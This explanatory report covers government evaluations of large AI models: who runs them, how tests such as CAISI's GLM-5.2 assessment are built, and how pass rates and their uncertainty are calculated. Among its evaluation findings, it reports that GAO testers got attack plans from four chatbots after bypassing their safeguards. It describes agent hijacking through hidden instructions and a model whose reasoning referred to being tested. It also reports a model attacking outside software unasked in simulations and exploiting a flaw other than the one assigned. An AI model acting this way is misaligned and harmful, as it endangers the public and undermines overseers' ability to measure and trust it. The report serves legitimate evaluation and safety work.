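# Government-run evaluations of large AI models: how they are designed, what pass rates they produce and how consistent the results are

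## What is a government-run evaluation, and who runs one?

A government-run evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a state body designs, carries out or mandates another organisation to carry out. The United Kingdom opened an institute for such testing in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries, including France and Japan, that have since set up similar organisations.

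Governments test AI models for quite different purposes. British testers try to find out whether a model could help an amateur grow a virus or break into a computer network, while Chinese regulators use tests to decide whether a chatbot may be released to the public. A result from one kind of test is seldom enough to answer the other question, so it helps to know who ran a test and why before looking at the score.

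### The terms

Most of the models tested are large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which human experts score 38%, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

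The pass rate is the share of tasks, questions or attempts that meet the test's success criterion, so its meaning depends on which of these the tester counted. A model that solves 12 of 40 hacking puzzles has a pass rate of 30% of tasks. If it instead solves a single puzzle in 3 of 10 tries, its pass rate is 30% of attempts, which doesn't measure how well it does on the other 39 puzzles.

Many tests require a model to take a series of actions. To break into a simulated network, for example, a model has to run commands, read the output and try again. It does this through a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and work in many steps. A simple scaffold is a loop that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. A token budget limits how much text the model may read and write during an attempt (a token is a word or part of one). With a budget of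 a million tokens, the attempt ends once the model has used them all, even if it hasn't finished the task.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters (the numbers set during training) are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, in June 2026.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse. A developer can train the model to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, or add a filter that blocks dangerous answers before the user sees them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Testers try many such attacks and report the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. If 20 out of 100 attempts work, the rate is 20%, and a lower rate is better.

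Governments test AI models for four main purposes: to measure dangerous capabilities, to decide whether a product may be offered or funded, to try out the test method itself, and to audit products already on the market. The work of the European Union's AI Office doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, and the office has stronger legal powers than most of the bodies described below.

### Measuring dangerous capabilities

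The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. Its staff test models' skill at hacking, chemistry and biology, and long unsupervised tasks. They look for abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as copying itself to other machines. They also attack safeguards and study the effects of AI on society. The institute says its methods range from automatically marked question sets to experiments with people. In one experiment, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols, some with a model's help and some with only the internet, so that researchers could measure how much the model added.

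No law obliges a developer to take part. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements. Beaumont (2025), who directs the institute, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. He also mentioned government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and a new research partnership with Google DeepMind.

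No later total seems to have appeared, but the testing continues. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). His assurance followed press reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

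The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses it, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

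NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks. They include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses rival states' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The list also includes defending American technology against foreign regulation and helping secure US dominance of international standards. The centre is therefore not a disinterested party when it reports on Chinese models, though this does not make its measurements wrong.

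The agreements date from two rounds. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the terms in outline:

- The centre may test models before and after release.
- Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
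- Experts from other parts of government may join in.
- Some of the testing can take place in classified settings.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen. No newer total seems to be public, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has since stopped publishing its research. The British and American totals are not directly comparable because UK AISI counts models and CAISI counts evaluations. A centre that tests a model before release and again afterwards may count it twice.

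UK AISI is also larger than its American counterpart. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan and estimates the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

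Testing is also voluntary for American developers. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. The order rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The National Security Agency sets the threshold for review with a classified benchmark (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*), so outsiders cannot check which models qualify. The White House completed the framework in August but did not release the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

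Neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to act on CAISI's results, Transformer notes. On the day of Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, OpenAI went further than the government and called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this partly to real concern and partly to business interest, since large, well-funded companies could handle such reviews more easily than their rivals.

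An institute doesn't need a developer's agreement to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2.

NIST also runs a separate voluntary programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses unpublished data to test how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Its first round was due to start in August 2026, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme measures useful performance more than danger, so its results are not directly comparable with CAISI's.

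### Deciding whether a product may be offered or funded

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, oversees the process and has registered hundreds of services. Developers can do much of the testing themselves, or commission it, using an official standard with fixed pass marks. This report counts the process as government-run because the state writes the criteria and checks the results, even when officials don't conduct the tests.

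South Korea uses evaluations to decide which AI developers get state support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five domestic teams to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others can build products, and it eliminates teams in rounds. Applying is voluntary, but teams in the programme must take the tests. A team that does badly loses its state backing, though it may still sell its model.

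The United States has taken a small step in this direction. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI systems. A developer whose system does poorly could lose a government customer but would keep its access to the market.

### Testing the test

National institutes also run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments launched in 2024 under a different name. The network has no authority over developers. Its members pool staff, language skills and methods, and each takes part under its own government's mandate. The network had run three joint exercises by the summer of 2025.

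One of them examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. Institutes or government offices from Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, and Australia contributed through its own researchers. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, says the exercise also aimed to develop a better shared way of testing, with more consistent results. If two teams in such an exercise give the same model different marks, their disagreement is also a finding, and one that an institute testing alone could not make.

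### Auditing products on the market

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. In spring 2026, after Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools, GAO investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They needed no agreement or special power because they used the kind of account any customer can buy.

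GAO randomly assigned two of the four AI products to a scenario about a bomb and the other two to one about an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO got usable information from all four after bypassing their safeguards. GAO released the findings on 18 November 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the findings contain no recommendations because GAO usually addresses those to federal agencies, and these were private products.

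Such an audit is realistic because the investigators used the products as a customer would, subject to the same filters and account suspensions. But it is also small. GAO ran one test per product, and agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance and gave no basis for ranking the four. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how far a person would get without a chatbot. This is a strong objection to any claim that the chatbots add danger, but a much weaker one to the simpler finding that their safeguards failed.

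### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act allows the office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the Union. The office can demand access to the model, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market.

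On paper, the office can therefore require what UK AISI and CAISSI have to request. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named model as of November 2026, so there is no record yet to show how it tests models. Its contribution to the public evidence so far has come through the joint exercises.

### How official tests differ from other tests

A developer knows its own model best because it has the training records, early versions and as much computing time as it chooses to use. But it also has a product to sell, and it decides what to publish. Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, have no product to sell, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

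Governments bring knowledge to evaluations that others lack. Anthropic, which has given government testers access to its systems, told CyberScoop that they have deep expertise in areas such as intelligence analysis and threat modelling. One jailbreak found through that collaboration was serious enough that the company rebuilt its safeguard architecture instead of patching it. A government institute can also test unreleased models from competing companies on the same private tasks, which no developer can do with its rivals' models.

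Published reports separate official and company testing less clearly, because developers often include an institute's findings in their own system cards, the documents they issue with a new model. Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI in the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and none credited to CAISI. The difference may reflect what each body found, or only what each company chose to publish.

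## How is an evaluation built, from access to the model to the published score?

Testers make many technical choices between getting access to a model and publishing a score, and some of these can change the score by more than the gap between rival models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes these choices in some detail, so this section uses it as a step-by-step example. The report is dated 8 July 2026, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model.

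### Getting the model and running it

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2's weights (its parameters) from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers instead of using an online service from Z.ai or another company. A hosting company can add filters to a model or update it without notice, and can see every question a tester sends. Self-hosting avoids these problems, but the results describe the downloaded model, not Z.ai's online product. CAISI warns that tests of the hosted services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

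CAISI next had to choose which version of GLM-5.2 to run. One version stores each of the model's weights as a 16-bit number (FP16), and a compressed version uses 8 bits (FP8). The compressed version needs about half the memory, but rounding the weights can make the answers worse. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.

CAISI then applied the settings that Z.ai recommends, which makes it harder to blame a low score on the tester. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and limits on how much text the model can take in and produce. CAISI also set the model to reason for as long as it could before answering.

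For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence level. Without this prompt, which is mostly a formatting instruction, scores were 5–10% lower. On each of the three mathematics benchmarks, less than four percentage points separate the best and worst of the five models that CAISI compares, so leaving out the prompt for the top model alone could have put it last.

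### Checking the set-up

A wrong setting can lower a score without causing a visible error. To catch such faults, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME 2026, which comes from an American school mathematics competition. Z.ai had published its own scores on both benchmarks, and CAISI reports that it reproduced them. If the compression or a wrong setting had seriously damaged the model, CAISI's scores should have been well below Z.ai's.

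The check is useful but fairly coarse. CAISI doesn't report Z.ai's scores or its own AIME 2026 result, so readers cannot see how close the match was. CAISI measured 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 2 points. A badly broken set-up would still be noticeable with that much error, but a loss of two or three points from compression might not be. Both benchmarks are also question-and-answer tests, so they don't test whether the model was working properly with software tools.

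A match also does not show that the developer's score was a fair measure of ability. If GLM-5.2 had been trained on the questions, Z.ai and CAISI would both have got matching, inflated scores. CAISI (2026) ran the same kind of check on DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, but only with GPQA-Diamond.

### Safeguards off, then on

CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without their system-level safeguards (the added filters), so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public versions have these filters on.

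CAISI left the model-level safeguards (the trained refusals) in place for every model, so some refusals may still have lowered the capability scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. Its real ability is presumably between the two.

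For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on, because these tests measured what a member of the public could get from the product. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models had no filters in either kind of test, since a person who runs a downloaded copy doesn't get any.

The safeguard tests therefore compare filtered American products with Chinese models without filters. That comparison seems right if the worry is someone misusing a downloaded copy. It is less informative about Z.ai's online service, which may have its own filters. Even for a downloaded copy, the results probably make the model look safer than it is, because its owner can edit the weights to remove the trained refusals. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

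### Benchmarks and graders

CAISI reports GLM-5.2's capabilities on nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Public? | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | Yes | Reaching any of 16 stages of an attack |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hacking puzzles | Yes | Solving the puzzle |
| PortBench | Rewriting command-line programs in another programming language | No | Passing hidden tests |
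| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 real software problems | Yes | Passing the relevant tests |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad track | Short-answer science problems | Yes | An answer that another model marks as correct |
| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | Yes | The correct choice |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024 and SMT 2025 | 30, 55 and 58 school mathematics problems | Yes | The correct answer |

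Public benchmarks let other people repeat the test, but models may have seen the tasks in training. OpenAI observed a similar problem on ExploitBench, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw in its assigned task, then recalled a different known flaw and broke in through that one. OpenAI thinks this may have inflated its scores on the benchmark.

A held-out benchmark, whose tasks the tester keeps from the public, gives better protection. PortBench is the only one among the nine. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it used two: PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. By July it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the results table and added ExploitBench. CAISI stated in the DeepSeek evaluation that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not picked them based on results. It made no such statement in the GLM-5.2 assessment. This doesn't mean that CAISI chose the tests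 to suit a conclusion, but the earlier assurance was useful, particularly because CAISI has a stake in American dominance.

The benchmarks that CAISI built for security and safeguards are all private. One, HijackEval, tests for agent hijacking, an attack in which instructions hidden in data make an AI agent act for the attacker. The model works in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contain the attacker's instructions. Another benchmark has 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, and a third has sensitive biology questions. Publishing these would let developers train a model to refuse those particular requests without making it safer in general.

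Most capability tasks have an answer that a program can check. In a hacking puzzle, the model must find a hidden string of text, and in a software task, its code must pass a set of tests. Safeguard tests are harder to mark because the marker has to judge whether a reply helps with the request. CAISI used other AI models to decide whether each reply was "fully compliant". It also counted the relevant keywords in each reply, since a model can appear to go along with a request and still say nothing useful. The biology benchmark measures compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer counts as a safeguard failure.

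Two testers can also score the same tasks differently. On ExploitBench, CAISI reports the share of all attack stages that a model reached. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any of them ends in complete control of the program. Scores from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

### The agent and its budget

For tasks that take many steps, CAISI used Inspect, a software package for testing models that UK AISI made freely available in April 2024. Inspect includes a simple scaffold called a ReAct agent (short for "reasoning and acting"). US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how such an agent works in their joint technical report on an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

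1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to list the files on a computer.
3. The software runs the command in a sealed-off environment, adds the output to the record and returns to the first step.

The loop ends when the model submits a solution or runs out of budget. Giving every model the same plain agent keeps the comparison simple, but a model may do better with tools designed for it. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, scaffold and token budget.

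The budget needs a unit, and simply counting tokens works badly for this kind of agent. Because the software resends the whole record at every step, the model reads the same text over and over. Rereading is cheap, since the computer can store most of the earlier work. CAISI therefore counts weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is everything the model writes. Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the software sends it.

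Suppose that a model works for 50 steps and the record grows steadily to 200,000 tokens. On average the software sends 100,000 tokens per step, which makes 5,000,000 in total. Suppose also that the model writes 60,000 tokens of its own. The weighted count is then:

60,000 + (0.23 × 200,000) + (0.02 × 5,000,000) = 60,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 206,000

Without weighting, the run's input and output would total 5,060,000 tokens, almost all from rereading. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task for SWE-Bench Verified and 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, so this invented run would use about two-fifths of the smaller budget.

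If the same run continues at the same pace to 100 steps, output and unique input double, to 120,000 and 400,000 tokens, but total input quadruples to 20 million because each step resends a longer record. The weighted count nearly triples, to 612,000, although the number of steps only doubles. The run would hit the smaller limit before it finished. A weighted budget therefore most restricts models that need many steps.

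The weights look like relative prices, but these differ considerably between developers. In the price list CAISI used for its DeepSeek evaluation, new input to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini costs 17% as much as output, and stored input 1.7%, which is close to CAISI's weights. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures are 50% and 0.4%. Two models with the same weighted budget may therefore cost quite different amounts to run.

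For ExploitBench, CAISI adapted the agent to match the benchmark's official version closely and used a different limit of 300 messages per task for each model. A message limit is easier to understand, but it lets a model that writes long messages produce more text. UK AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising these limits changes how capable a model appears.

Finally, CAISI combined results from 15 benchmarks, including some older ones, into a single estimate of ability using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. On this estimate, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The published report lists the individual scores and their margins of error alongside Z.ai's own claims.

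### Testing a closed model before release

An institute that tests a closed model before release depends on what the developer provides. An early example is the test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, it was the first test the American and British institutes ran together and the American institute's first evaluation of any kind. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the test, along with a separate assessment by METR.

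US AISI and UK AISI had "a limited period of access" before the release but don't say how many days. They first ran trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for anything that might be limiting the model's performance. After adjusting the prompts and the test environment, they ran the full set and reviewed the results, and still found and corrected a few bugs in the tasks.

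This trial period matters because users will have months to learn how to get the best out of a model, while testers have only a short time. It also makes comparisons less even. The institutes tuned their agents to work well with the new Claude and its predecessor, then used the same agents on two OpenAI models. They accepted this because they mainly wanted to know whether the new model was much better at potentially harmful tasks, and tuning in its favour made them less likely to miss such a jump. But a small lead for Claude in these tests could just reflect the tuning.

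US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, using question sets, agent tasks and a scientific expert who watched the model at work. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October. The findings became public on 19 November, without UK AISI's biology results. The technical report warns that the institutes tested a pre-release version, that an updated version might behave differently, and that the results should not be taken as a verdict on whether the model was safe to release.

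UK AISI followed a similar pattern when it tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but this time it studied whether the model would take harmful actions that nobody had asked for, and whether people could monitor its reasoning. OpenAI gave the testers access to Astra's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI's interface was also supposed to supply summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% of them were missing in some long simulated hacking runs.

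Time was short again for UK AISI's monitoring tests. OpenAI mentions "a limited amount of testing time" without giving a number of days, and the institute couldn't complete the part in which Astra would have worked as an agent. The document gives a firm figure only for Apollo Research, a private evaluator, which had three days and could see the chain of thought on two of them. UK AISI may have had longer. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the period was so short and partly because Astra's reasoning often referred to the possibility of being tested.

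The findings first appeared in OpenAI's system card on 3 September, the day the company began releasing the model. UK AISI published its own post on one of the tests on 28 September. A developer that publishes first may still report bad news. OpenAI's card, for example, includes the institute's finding that Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations. But readers had to rely on the company's account for more than three weeks, and they can't repeat the test on the pre-release version. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat most of CAISI's public benchmarks.

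Testing before release gives the developer a chance to change the product. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. By contrast, CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 came three weeks after people had started downloading the model, too late to influence the released version.

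But a developer can decline to give evaluators access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The institute had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted it to selected American organisations. The British government said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, and Ticong found no public explanation for the change.

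## What does a pass rate measure, and how uncertain is it?

Testers can calculate a pass rate from a list of successes and failures in several ways, and the same list can give 20% or 60% depending on the method. Chance also affects the pass rate, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

### Five ways to score the same results

Suppose that a model attempts five hacking tasks, four times each. Every task has ten steps, and an attempt succeeds only if the model completes all of them. These results are invented:

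| Task | Successful attempts | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 of 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 3 |

The simplest measure is the mean success rate per attempt. The model succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, so it scores 40%.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The model solved tasks 1, 2 and 3 at least once in four attempts, so its pass@4 is 60%. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. The model solved only task 1 on all four attempts, so its pass^4 is 20%.

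If k is smaller than the number of attempts, the tester can average over every possible group of k attempts. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. On task 3, for example, three of the six possible pairs of attempts include the one success, so pass@2 is 50%. No pair contains two successes, so pass^2 is zero. Over all five tasks, pass@2 averages 50% and pass^2 averages 30%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace the two formulas to earlier work by Chen and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues.

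Averaging the pass rate across tasks before calculating pass@4 can overstate the result. Applying the overall rate of 40% to every task would give a pass@4 of 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. That assumes the model would often solve tasks 4 and 5 if it kept trying, and nothing in the results suggests this.

Partial credit counts progress on unfinished tasks. The model completed 35 of 50 steps on average, so it scores 70%. A threshold converts any of these scores into a pass or fail. With a pass mark of 55%, this model fails on mean success per attempt but passes on pass@4 or partial credit.

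The right measure depends on how people will use the model. A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success, so pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, fits that case best. It may exaggerate the danger, though, because a failed attack on a real network can alert the defenders. A company that lets an agent handle customers' accounts every day should care more about pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

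Comparisons between models can also change with k. Milletarì and Kundu tested two versions of one model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on about 500 simulated business tasks. One version had extra training that rewarded successful attempts, and it had a clearly higher success rate per attempt (for example, 62% against 48% on banking support). But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and the two versions' pass@20 rates were nearly equal. Milletarì and Kundu suggest that the training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

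Partial credit is useful for comparing models that rarely finish a task, but a model can get a respectable score without completing any. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on ExploitBench. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not reach the most serious attack stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 tasks.

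PortBench also gives partial credit. CAISI reports the share of hidden tests that a rewritten program passes, so GLM-5.2's score of 42% doesn't mean that 42% of its programs worked.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

A model with a 40% chance of success won't succeed exactly four times in every ten attempts. For a pass rate p from n independent results, the standard error of this chance variation is:

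standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

GPT-5.5 scored 81% on the 489 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. If each task counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, which matches the figure CAISI publishes. In May 2026 CAISI described the score as the share of tasks solved, and in July as the share of test cases passed, although it reported 81% for GPT-5.5 both times. The published standard error fits the May description.

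A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. With plenty of data, it extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows standard errors on some charts and 95% intervals on others, so readers need to check the captions before comparing error bars.

This simple interval works badly with few attempts. For one success in ten, it runs from −9% to 29%, even though a pass rate can't be negative. If every attempt succeeds, the standard error is zero, as though the model could never fail. CAISI's table, for example, lists GPT-5.5's score on the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025 as "100.0 ± 0.0".

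The Wilson interval, a common alternative, avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, its two limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 correct answers out of 30, this gives 89–100%. For ten attempts, the intervals are very wide:

| Successes | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
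| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |

Models have produced these four results on The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 solved it once in ten attempts, while the two most capable models solved it six and seven times. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved it three times in UK AISI's first tests of the model and six times in later tests described in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

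Suppose two models with the same true success rate make ten attempts each and succeed nine times in total. Chance alone would split the successes 3 to 6, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. A gap of that size is therefore weak evidence that one model is better, or that Mythos Preview improved between the two tests. The gap between 1 and 7 successes is much stronger evidence, since chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. The gap between 6 and 7 is almost no evidence of a difference.

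Ten attempts can thus separate the best models on a cyber range from the worst, but they can't rank models with similar results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true pass rates of 30% and 60%, a tester would need roughly 40 attempts per model. This would be expensive on The Last Ones, where UK AISI and CAISI allow up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The average number of steps completed uses more of the information in each attempt, so it may be a better basis for ranking, but the Kimi K3 assessment gives no intervals for it.

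### More attempts or more tasks?

These intervals measure the uncertainty in the pass rate for repeated attempts at one simulated network. A thousand attempts would make them very narrow but wouldn't show how well the model attacks a different network.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose that a tester draws M tasks at random from a large pool and runs each one N times. Then:

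(standard error)² = V / M + W / (N × M)

V measures how much the model's true success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

In their worked example, Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks, each with a true success rate drawn at random between 0 and 100%, and made 20 attempts at each. The average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. If a tester wrongly treated the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

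The formula also helps in choosing how many tasks to use and how many times to run each. With tasks like these, running 20 tasks 20 times each gives an expected standard error of about 6.8 points. Running each task 100 times takes five times as many attempts and only reduces the standard error to 6.5. Running 40 tasks ten times each takes the same 400 attempts as the original plan and reduces it to 5.0.

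CAISI may have underestimated this kind of uncertainty in its ExploitBench scores. It gives GLM-5.2's score as 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points, which is surprisingly small for 41 tasks. CAISI doesn't explain the calculation, but the standard errors for all four models match what the simple formula gives for 1,968 independent results. That number equals 41 tasks × 16 stages × 3 runs, although the number of runs is a guess.

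If CAISI did calculate it this way, the figure is too small for a claim about browser flaws in general. The stages of an attack are not independent, because a model that fails at an early stage is unlikely to reach the later ones. If scores on individual tasks typically differ from the average by 20 points, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 3 points. The problem doesn't seem to affect CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI's standard error of 2.9 points for GLM-5.2 matches the formula's result for 285 puzzles, each counted once.

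In February 2026, NIST published guidance on this question, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions that the benchmark might have included. They analysed the results of 22 models on three benchmarks.

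According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, the usual standard error on GPQA-Diamond was valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A tester could therefore be right that one model beat another on these questions but lack good evidence that it is better at graduate-level science.

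Keller and colleagues also try a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the AI models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. It assumes that the difficulties follow a common statistical distribution. If this and its other assumptions hold, it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy results, the table results were more consistent across repeated attempts but varied more from question to question. A tester would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions about tables and from repeating questions about fallacies.

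The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty of the questions for the models. NIST suggests that the questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

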